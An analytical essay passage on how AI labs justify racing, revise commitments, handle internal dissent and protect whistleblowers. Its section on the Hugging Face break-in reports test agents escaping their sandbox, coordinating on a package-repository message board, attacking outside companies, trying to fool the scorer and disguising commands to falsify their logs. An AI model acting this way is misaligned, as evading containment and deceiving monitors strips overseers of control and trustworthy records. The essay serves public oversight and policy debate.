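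A lab's story is hardest to revise when staff can count any event in its favour. Suppose they believe that the world needs a careful lab in the lead. If a rival releases a dangerous model, they take it as proof of the need. If the rival improves its safeguards, they credit their own lab's example. When their own model misbehaves, they conclude that only a leading lab could have found the problem, and when it behaves well, that their methods work. But an event supports a belief only if it would be less likely if the belief were false, so these events can't all support theirs. The belief may still be true, though staff would need other grounds for it. They could test themselves by stating in advance what would change their minds.

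### The race argument as its holders make it

In the second pacing essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei argues that many companies and states can build powerful AI, so the risk depends mostly on how they do it. He rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks a careful lab can lower the risk for everyone. Other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and they have to match its good practices to compete for staff. Its published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry, and its models can help defend against careless or malicious ones.

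Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he also relies on a claim about rivals. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

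This argument is serious because, if powerful AI is coming anyway, a lab that refuses to take part avoids complicity but may leave the world worse off. Leading gives a lab more influence over others, but Amodei concedes that it also speeds up the whole field, which is the main drawback.

Much of the lab's story depends on the claim that AI can be built safely, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts it. If the claim is false, a careful lab in the lead only reaches the disaster sooner. Amodei's promise to stop would cover that case, but he doesn't say what evidence would persuade him to stop, so outsiders can't check whether he has seen it.

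### A number the lab estimates for itself

Suppose a lab can continue or stop, and continuing carries a 10% risk of global catastrophe. If it stops, there is a chance *k* that a less careful rival takes the lead, which makes the risk 15%. Otherwise the field slows and the risk falls to 5%. As a percentage, the risk after stopping is therefore 15*k* + 5(1 − *k*), or 5 + 10*k*.

| Chance that a careless rival takes over (*k*) | Risk if the lab stops | Safer choice |
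|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8% | Stop |
| 0.5 | 10% | Neither |
| 0.7 | 12% | Continue |

The two choices are equally risky at *k* = 0.5. Someone who puts *k* at 0.4 and someone who puts it at 0.6 can agree about every danger in the table and still favor opposite choices. The lab makes its own estimate of *k*, and the people who make it often own shares that would lose value if the lab concluded it should stop.

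The lab's opinion of its own safeguards also matters. If staff think continuing carries an 8% risk, they should continue whenever *k* is above 0.3, but if they think the risk is 13%, they should continue only if *k* is above 0.8.

Nobody can easily check the estimate of *k*, because a lab that keeps going doesn't learn what its rivals would have done if it had stopped. If several labs guess that *k* is high and keep going, each will seem to have been right, even if all of them were willing to slow down.

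The labs can also change *k* through an agreement. Suppose that if one lab stops alone, there is a 60% chance that a careless American rival takes over and, independently, a 20% chance that a Chinese one does. Then *k* is 1 − (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.68, and stopping brings a risk of 11.8%. If an agreement among American labs cuts the 60% chance to 10%, *k* falls to 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28, and the risk after stopping falls to 7.8%. The lab should now stop, although nobody has changed their mind about how dangerous AI is. Someone can therefore accept the race argument and still campaign for a joint slowdown.

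### The promise Anthropic withdrew

In February 2026 Anthropic applied the race argument to its own rules when it dropped its promise to keep the risk from its models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. The company also gave practical reasons: its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to regulate, and a single company probably couldn't meet some of the strictest requirements. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that Anthropic would not have helped anyone by stopping training models.

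Chris Painter of METR worried, also in TIME, that without fixed thresholds the danger could build gradually without ever setting off an alarm. A second objection is that Anthropic no longer promises to hold back when rivals are racing ahead, which is when the old promise mattered most. A promise with that exception does little to reassure competitors.

Anthropic's best defence is that if it would not have kept the old promise, leaving it in the policy would have misled everyone who relied on it. That defence is reasonable, but Anthropic gave up the promise when it conflicted with the race argument, which shows that the company found the race argument harder to revise.

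The February change is also hard to reconcile with the Race to the Top, in which Amodei expects rivals to copy Anthropic's good example. The new policy is based on the assumption that they would take advantage of its restraint. Both can be true if rivals copy only the practices that require little sacrifice. In that case, Anthropic's example would lead other labs to publish system cards and adopt its testing methods, but would do little to make them pause.

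### The case for learning from release

OpenAI's best-known approach to handling risk is iterative deployment. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), the company argued that a gradual transition to AGI gives the public, governments and institutions time to adapt, and that a lab learns most by releasing systems and quickly correcting them. When it held back the full version of the language model GPT-2 for much of 2019, OpenAI was treating weaker systems with great care to prepare for AGI, which it pictured as a sudden event. By 2025 it had given up that view and expected a long series of models, each of which would teach it how to make the next one safe.

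OpenAI's staff saw failures in the long-task model that its tests had missed, which is good evidence for part of this. Real use reveals problems that tests don't. A lab that withheld every model would know less about them, and the public would encounter powerful AI all at once.

The policy works best when the possible harm grows slowly. Suppose the worst failure of one model would cost $10 million and each new model doubles that figure. The lab can then learn from a $10 million accident before it risks a $20 million one. If the next model instead raises the figure a thousandfold, the lab learns too late to prevent a $10 billion accident. Nobody can reliably predict how much the next model will raise the possible harm.

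David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety lead, wrote an essay against iterative deployment for The Atlantic in October 2026. That month he also told NPR that the "culture is broken" at the company (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). His criticism of the culture goes beyond the policy, because a lab can only learn from its releases if staff report problems candidly and managers are willing to slow down in response.

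Supporters of iterative deployment can also fit it to almost any result. If users find a serious flaw, supporters can say that the loop of release and correction is working, and if users don't, that the model was safe to release. Only a failure that is too large to correct afterwards, or one that happens before release, would clearly count against it. OpenAI had a pre-release failure in July 2026.

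### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well AI agents can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve hidden data. The agents were supposed to work alone in a sealed environment. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that the agents had reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One of the companies was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

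*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that three researchers from outside safety groups, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and the outside researchers published theirs the same day. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), also published that day, describes the reports and what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

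The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had made contact with each other through a software package repository, which they had turned into a message board. In less than a week they posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things she had wrong at the start, although she had followed the news of the incident:

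- She had expected a few separate escapes, or one agent with helpers, and found large teams.
- She had taken reports of agents "leaving notes" for a misunderstanding, but found several message boards.
- She had assumed that the agents wanted the answer keys. In fact they had found a general way to work out any flag, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information on how to fool the automated scorer.
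- Some agents risked failing their own task so that the group could learn something.
- Agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained a command that disguised a different one running in the background.

The last finding matters most for anyone who relies on monitoring. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, but human reviewers read the same records. The disguised commands the investigators found were small and fairly obvious. Better-disguised commands would have been harder to find, so the 7% figure may be too low.

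Cotra thinks the incident was "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, compared with the cheating that labs had reported six months earlier. She expects that within another six months, leading models will be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company, and thinks this could grow into control of the company and later of much more. This is her personal view, and each step is uncertain. A reader of the essay suggested a simpler explanation, that the models were trying very hard to finish a task and found that communicating and hiding information helped. If that is right, the agents' motives were less sinister, but a more capable group of them wouldn't be much safer.

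The incident was hard for staff to classify as a familiar kind of problem. When an agent edits its own tests, staff can see it as a bug or ordinary reward hacking, and engineers can lock the files. Here, hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated worked together for days against a company that had nothing to do with their task, and neither description fit that well. Outside investigators had also seen the logs, so people at other labs didn't have to rely on OpenAI's account. Staff at those labs could still have dismissed it as OpenAI's problem. Amodei warned against this and urged every leading company to act as if the break-in had happened to it.

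### Calls to slow down

Some leaders had begun to change their account before the break-in. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On 4 June, according to Axios's timeline, it became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. At the same time, it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. The break-in can't have caused that call, though it probably persuaded others.

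A week after OpenAI's disclosure, staff from several labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to control the speed of automated AI development. Like the calculation of *k*, the statement describes a trap in which each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Kaplan of Anthropic signed the open letter, which had more than 1,200 signatories within a day or so, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

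The petition asks for the ability to slow down but doesn't commit anyone to doing so. That made it easy to sign, both for people who wanted an immediate pause and for people who never expected to need one. But the signatures gave every lab new information about its rivals. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI lab Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement would create common knowledge, meaning that people know a view is widely shared and know that others know it too. A researcher who had assumed that nobody at a rival lab would accept a slowdown now had the names of some people who might, and good reason to lower *k*.

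More than 50 other companies told a different story that summer, signing a letter that argued models with freely downloadable weights are essential to American leadership in AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. An agreement among the biggest labs would need to account for developers who build on such models, or *k* would stay high for reasons those labs couldn't control.

### Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei

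On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned in seven posts on X. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He accused them of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and warned that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

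*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Coxon's complaint that the labs' safety work couldn't keep up with the pressure to compete, and that private companies shouldn't be making such a decision alone. He did not call the safety work fake. He thought his colleagues at Anthropic understood the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". This is the race argument, and Coxon left because of it. He suggested that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

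Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Fortune (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, also confirmed that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, though neither he nor Hubinger resigned with Coxon.

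These replies helped Coxon's first post reach 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's blog post. Jan Leike's announcement in 2024 that he was resigning from OpenAI over safety had reached about 6 million. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement on the risk of extinction in 2023, so the belief was not news. It was newer for a serving safety leader to give a number and admit that the company had no plan. The 10% is one man's estimate, and a few public replies can't show what most of the staff think.

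Coxon's critics pointed out that he had been at Anthropic only briefly and that The Wall Street Journal had his story 18 minutes before he posted it, but planning for publicity doesn't make a warning false. He also left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. His case fits Staw's finding that people are less attached to choices they didn't make, since he had little personal stake in Anthropic's founding decision. But he had spent years building AI models, and many other new employees stayed.

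Amodei responded within days. He published the first pacing essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on 12 September and told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The essay argues for slowing down because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly by helping to build its successors, and because the Hugging Face incident showed what misaligned agents could do together. Amodei feared that in six to 12 months a group of such agents might be able to take over much of the internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

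Amodei proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. But Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

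Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei therefore agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe soon, but they acted differently. Coxon left and floated a ban, Hubinger stayed to work on a problem he thought unsolved, and Amodei kept building while asking the industry to slow down. paddo concludes that the dispute was never about the danger but about who gets to be in control. That is partly right, since Coxon didn't think a private company should decide. But the three may also disagree about *k* and about whether an extra year would be enough. According to CTech, Coxon believed that the break-in had made agreements between American labs "more viable", so his estimate of *k* under an agreement may have been lower than Amodei's.

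### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei's account had moved a long way since January. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had argued that nobody could stop AI or even slow it substantially, because other companies would carry on if one held back, and autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. He hoped only that restricting China's access to chips might allow development to slow slightly.

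In September he gave a different explanation for his earlier opposition to a pause. He thought the calls for one in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about alignment. He compared doing alignment research on them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so he thought an extra year or two would now be valuable. This is a good reason to want more time, but it doesn't answer the January objection that rivals would use the same time to get ahead. To address that objection, he relied on coordination and government support.

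Leaders can also change their minds more easily when they can say that circumstances have changed. Amodei could recommend slowing down without admitting that the people who asked for it in 2023 were right. His explanation may be accurate, since the models had changed. It may also be how leaders abandon a public commitment, because few are willing to admit a mistake.

A less charitable explanation is that Anthropic was ahead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), by a critic of technology executives' manifestos, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed rules for the race. A joint slowdown could preserve a leader's advantage, and Amodei promised that labs could gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage. Still, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies were not in the lead, responded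 favourably. A better test will come if a rival overtakes Anthropic, because a company that supported pacing only to protect its lead would then lose that reason to support it.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, challenges Amodei from the other side. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he doubts a domestic slowdown can be enough. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that America was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing. Amodei would keep building, but more slowly. Both fear losing to China, but Lifland thinks a pause could change what China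 does, so he treats *k* as something to find out.

### From a changed account to changed conduct

People can quickly change what they say about risk. A new account is better evidence that a company's conduct has changed when the company has to spend time or money on it, when outsiders can check it, and when the company sticks to it even if rivals don't follow.

The clearest change of that kind at Anthropic is the access it has given METR since October. It satisfies the second condition well, because the evaluators can publish their risk analysis without Anthropic's approval. In September, paddo wrote that agreeing with Coxon had "cost nothing and changed nothing", and this access shows that "changed nothing" was too harsh. But evaluators observe a company's pace without slowing it. OpenAI did lose time when it paused some training and shelved a model that August and September, although much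 of the research moved to other models.

By November Amodei wanted a law limiting the speed of AI development, to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and reported that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following such rules voluntarily. He still held that Anthropic should stay at the frontier and that stopping was infeasible. This is roughly what path dependence would predict, since the change of pace was real but the company still considers its overall course the only sensible one.

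The rate of progress would be the most direct evidence of whether the labs have slowed down. METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its historical rate in October, a month after the first essay. It was too soon to judge then, because models already in training would keep improving for a while even if a company had sincerely decided to slow down. If the estimate is no lower by mid-2027, that delay will no longer be a good explanation for the fast progress.

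## How disagreement is voiced, and what happens to it

Coxon and Hubinger voiced their worries about Anthropic to millions of people, but most employees who doubt a decision never mention it to anyone who could change it. Studies of ordinary companies and hospitals explain much of this silence. Employees at AI labs have further reasons to stay quiet, including confidentiality rules, unvested shares and the belief that a rival is close behind.

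### Why people keep quiet

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, management scholars at New York University, argued in 2000 that silence can be a trait of a whole organization, not just of its timid members. In their theory, it starts with managers who dislike criticism and assume that employees are self-interested, that managers know best and that agreement is healthy. These managers keep decisions at the top and give staff few ways to report bad news. Employees then share stories about what happened to people who complained and conclude that speaking up is risky and useless, a belief new colleagues can adopt without testing it.

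Three years later, Morrison, Milliken and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% remembered at least one time when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. They most often feared that others would see them as negative and that this would damage relationships they valued, while fewer mentioned punishment. The sample is small, but the answers suggest that a promise not to retaliate addresses only one of the reasons for silence.

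Amy Edmondson of Harvard defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that members can safely take risks such as admitting a mistake or asking a naive question. In 1999 she published a study of 51 teams at a furniture manufacturer, based on surveys, interviews and observation. Teams with more psychological safety discussed errors and asked for help more often, and teams that did so tended to perform better. The study can't rule out that performing well made teams feel safe, rather than the other way round.

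An earlier study by Edmondson is more useful for anyone who reads a lab's incident figures. She expected the better-led of eight hospital units to make fewer drug errors, but they had more recorded errors. A second researcher, who didn't know the error rates, found that staff in those units talked about mistakes more openly, so they had probably reported more of their errors rather than made more. Suppose one lab team has 10 incidents and reports 80% of them, while another has 20 and reports 30%. Executives see eight reports from the first team and six from the second, and may conclude that the second team's model is safer.

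James Detert and Edmondson looked in 2011 for the unspoken rules that people follow when they decide whether to speak. They began with interviews of nearly 200 people at a large technology company and then ran surveys elsewhere. Five rules kept coming up:

- Don't criticize something the boss may have created or feel attached to.
- Don't raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
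- Don't embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Expect your career to suffer if you speak up.

People who believed these rules more strongly kept quiet more often, even after the researchers accounted for other known causes of silence. Employees often bring such beliefs from earlier jobs, so a chief executive who sincerely asks for criticism may still hear very little of it.

The rule about having solid data before speaking up probably does the most harm in an AI lab. It works well enough for reporting a faulty invoice system, but nobody has solid data on a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and an employee who waits for it will speak up too late. Boisjoly had the same problem the night before the Challenger launch, when he couldn't quantify his concern.

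### Appointed critics and real ones

A company can try to overcome silence by assigning someone to object. Janis recommended a devil's advocate at every meeting, and the Senate committee criticized the intelligence agencies for not using them on Iraq.

Charles Schwenk combined the experiments on devil's advocacy in a 1990 meta-analysis. Participants, mostly students, worked on business problems. Those who received an expert's recommendation and a critique of it made better decisions than those who received only the recommendation. The results were inconclusive for dialectical inquiry, a more elaborate method in which a second adviser builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions.

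Criticism also has drawbacks. In a 1986 experiment, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found that groups using either technique produced better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were more eager to work together again. These differences matter more to colleagues who will face another release decision in two months than to students who will never meet again.

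In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested whether dissent has to be sincere to improve a group's thinking. Groups discussed a personal injury case with either a person who sincerely held a minority view or someone whom the experimenter had openly asked to play devil's advocate. The role-player's own opinion was unknown, agreed with the role or contradicted it. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better ideas than any of the role-players. In a related experiment that year, people who faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for what they already believed.

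Surprisingly, the role-player who really did agree with the role had less effect than the real dissenter, despite being no less sincere. Listeners may therefore discount any critic they know was assigned to object. Nemeth's result doesn't contradict Schwenk's, because Schwenk compared an appointed critic with no critic. A lab should first look for someone who actually thinks the release is a mistake, and appoint a critic if nobody does.

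Even sincere critics can lose influence when their objections become predictable. James Thomson, a former White House official, recalled that President Johnson used to greet one doubter about the Vietnam War as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Everyone knew what the doubter would say, so they could hear him out without changing course. Employees whose job is to criticize a lab's risk reports, such as Anthropic's stress-testing team, could face the same problem, even though they are free to write what they believe.

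### The routes open to lab staff

| Route | Who can act on it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open debate in meetings or on Slack | Managers and colleagues | Everyone sees who objected |
| Anonymous report | Compliance staff, sometimes the board | A small team can guess the author |
| Approach to a director | The board, which can overrule the chief executive | The employee has gone over the boss's head |
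| Petition | Executives, other labs and governments | The wording has to suit hundreds of people |
| Resignation | The public and the colleagues who stay | The employee loses access to the evidence |
| Regulator | Officials with legal powers | The law covers only some people and some concerns |
| Press | The public | The source may break a contract or reveal a secret |

Labs have a culture of open debate. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that there was a lot of debate inside the company "and that's a good thing". According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" when critics complained about its treatment of staff.

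An anonymous hotline offers less protection when few people know the information being reported. If five people have seen a worrying log, the manager who reads an anonymous report about it has only five suspects. In 2012 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic described a partial remedy, the information escrow, which holds a complaint unopened until a second person complains about the same thing, so nobody has to be the first to come forward. However, if only one person has noticed an urgent danger, the complaint stays unopened.

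Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, says the personnel department gave him an official warning for sharing a memo with the board. The memo argued that the company's protection against espionage was too weak, and he shared it after a major security incident, as thezvi recounts in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, in 2024. The stated reason was leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner says he had sent outside researchers a harmless planning document for comment. OpenAI has denied that his memo to the board led to the dismissal.

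In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' written frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. One of their four dimensions, risk governance, covers who decides, who challenges the decision, audits, board oversight, transparency and risk culture.

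| | Median company | A company that copied the best peer on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The gap between the typical company and the best available practice is widest in governance. Companies also have the least excuse there, because banks and power stations worked out long ago how to make a risk officer independent, while nobody yet knows how to measure some AI risks. Yet the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75% for its version of the role, and only three other companies mentioned anything similar. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

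Stelling and colleagues also found that the frameworks often leave unclear who has the final decision or a veto, so an employee who disagrees doesn't know whom to persuade. But the scores measure only what the documents contain, and the researchers acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice. Staff can argue freely at a company whose framework never mentions it, or be afraid to use a hotline that the framework describes well. Anthropic and OpenAI have also revised their rules since. An anonymous staff survey would be better evidence of whether people speak up.

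### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticizing the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

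The news site Vox revealed the practice that month. Sam Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he hadn't known about the clause and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and bore his signature. OpenAI dropped the policy and released most former employees from their promises.

Such an agreement silences individuals and also distorts outsiders' picture of the lab. If employees who leave with complaints sign it and those who leave without complaints have nothing to say, the public hears nothing from either group and can't tell them apart. The secrecy clause made this worse because outsiders didn't know that the silence had been bought.

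In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to give up agreements that ban criticism of risks, to support open criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. The signatories accepted that staff should protect trade secrets and that, once an adequate internal process existed, staff should use it before going public.

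Their main legal complaint was that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while much of what worried them was legal.

Kokotajlo also described pressure that wasn't financial. He told Fortune (2024) that staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying teams had a growing say over what was fit to publish. OpenAI didn't respond to that report. If he was right, researchers could still disagree in private, but colleagues at other labs would have heard less of their disagreement.

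### What the law protects now

| | Whom it protects | What they can report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Serious danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, with the EU's whistleblower directive | People who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of the AI Act | Reporting tool open since November 2025; protection due to apply from August 2026 |
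| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Private-sector AI workers | Security flaws, breaches of law, and "substantial and specific" dangers | A bill, not law |

SB 53 requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and brief their officers and directors on reports at least every quarter. This partly addresses Morrison and Milliken's point about futility, since people are more likely to report a problem if they can see that someone dealt with the last one.

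The act's coverage is narrow, however. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also shortened the list of people the act protects. An engineer outside the safety teams who happens to find a log showing a danger may not qualify, although California's general law still protects any employee who reports a crime or other violation of the law.

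The act also makes it an offence for a large developer to break its own published framework, with fines of up to $1 million. An employee in the protected group can therefore safely report that the company has ignored its own rules. But Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a framework says only that the company "may consider" a pause, that commitment is hard to break, so an employee would find it hard to report a breach.

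Staff in Europe can write directly and anonymously to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises the most capable models. Staff in San Francisco can too, but if they're fired for it, they probably can't rely on a European court to get their jobs back.

The American bill would go further than SB 53 by protecting warnings about dangers that are neither illegal nor catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for such laws, use the Hugging Face break-in as an example. They write that if an OpenAI employee had foreseen the escape and told a government agency, it is unclear whether present federal law would have given that person any protection.

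Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (US Congress, 2025) in May 2025. PolicySoup's bill tracker page of the same name still listed it in committee in July 2026. In June, two of its sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, had proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time covering contractors too. The Washington Sun reported that Congress was still working on the defence bill on 3 December.

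### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety teams. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, Korbak as the technical contact for METR. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases and, according to the three, coined the word "pacing" for a managed slowdown.

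OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A week later, the three published a letter to the company's safety committees, and each gave an account of their dismissal on X.

| | What the researcher says OpenAI gave as the reason | The researcher's answer |
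|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He removed sensitive details first, kept his managers informed and shared no company secrets |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the mistaken click within minutes |

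In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also denied leaking a story about Astra to The Information, a technology news site. The story was about a possible loss of monitorability, meaning humans' ability to follow a model's reasoning. They said the story had damaged their attempt to get several labs to agree on limits. They added that the internal rules for the Hugging Face investigation were still being written during the investigation, and that Korbak had followed the rules in place at the time.

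OpenAI rejected this account. It told NPR that all three employees had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader wrote that the company doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

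*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI has not published the specific violations. METR declined to comment to NPR. So outsiders have three detailed explanations from people with an obvious interest, and a general accusation from a company that may be unable to give details without exposing private or secret material. Both accounts could be partly true, since the three may have broken a written rule that nobody had enforced while relations were good. To settle it, an investigator would need the messages, the policy on the day each was sent, and evidence of how other employees who did similar things were treated.

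The three worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. So far it has not, and in November it named METR among the outside organizations for its first embedded assessments.

The effect on those who remain is much the same whoever is right. Employees who know only that the three talked to outsiders and lost their jobs will talk to outsiders less, while those who know exactly what the three did wrong can avoid doing it. If an employee has $1.5 million in unvested shares and sees a 2% chance of being dismissed for sending a frank message to an evaluator, the message has an expected cost of $30,000. If uncertainty about the rules raises that chance to 10%, the expected cost rises to $150,000, and nearly all the benefit still goes to other people.

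Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings show the danger of leaving companies to supervise themselves. Koch also works with AI whistleblowers and co-wrote the article supporting the federal bill. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI.

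An earlier case had the same ambiguity. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Cases like these are hard to judge one at a time. A company that wants to remove a critic can usually find a broken rule to cite, but some critics really have broken rules, and an employer can't reasonably promise to keep everyone who objects to a launch.

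### When numbers and scarcity help

A petition reduces the risk of being the first to object, since a company can dismiss three people far more easily than several hundred. By the dismissed researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees signed the pacing petition in July. The company already had more than 3,000 staff in 2025, so at most about 13% signed. Even so, any executive who read the list would have known that ignoring the subject could upset many employees who are hard to replace.

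Researchers and other employees told Curi that in these ways they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with lawmakers in several states. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. The OpenAI spokesperson said instead that the company's positions are based mainly on what it sees in its own technology and how fast that technology is advancing.

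Timing doesn't help much in determining whether advances in the technology or staff protests changed the executives' position, because both happened in the same months. Internal messages might help if they showed executives citing the staff's views when they changed position. The employees also have a reason to exaggerate their influence, and the company has a reason to play it down, because few chief executives want to appear overruled by their staff.

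The influence Curi describes belongs largely to star researchers. A safety evaluator in a first job can sign the same petition but has much less bargaining power. The clearest results so far concern lobbying and political donations, where a lab gives up less by changing its policy than it would by delaying a model.

Curi reports that officials in Washington found the results confusing because companies opposed some proposals and supported others at different times. Internal disagreement can make a lab a less reliable negotiating partner even when it improves the policy.

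### What happens when the worried leave

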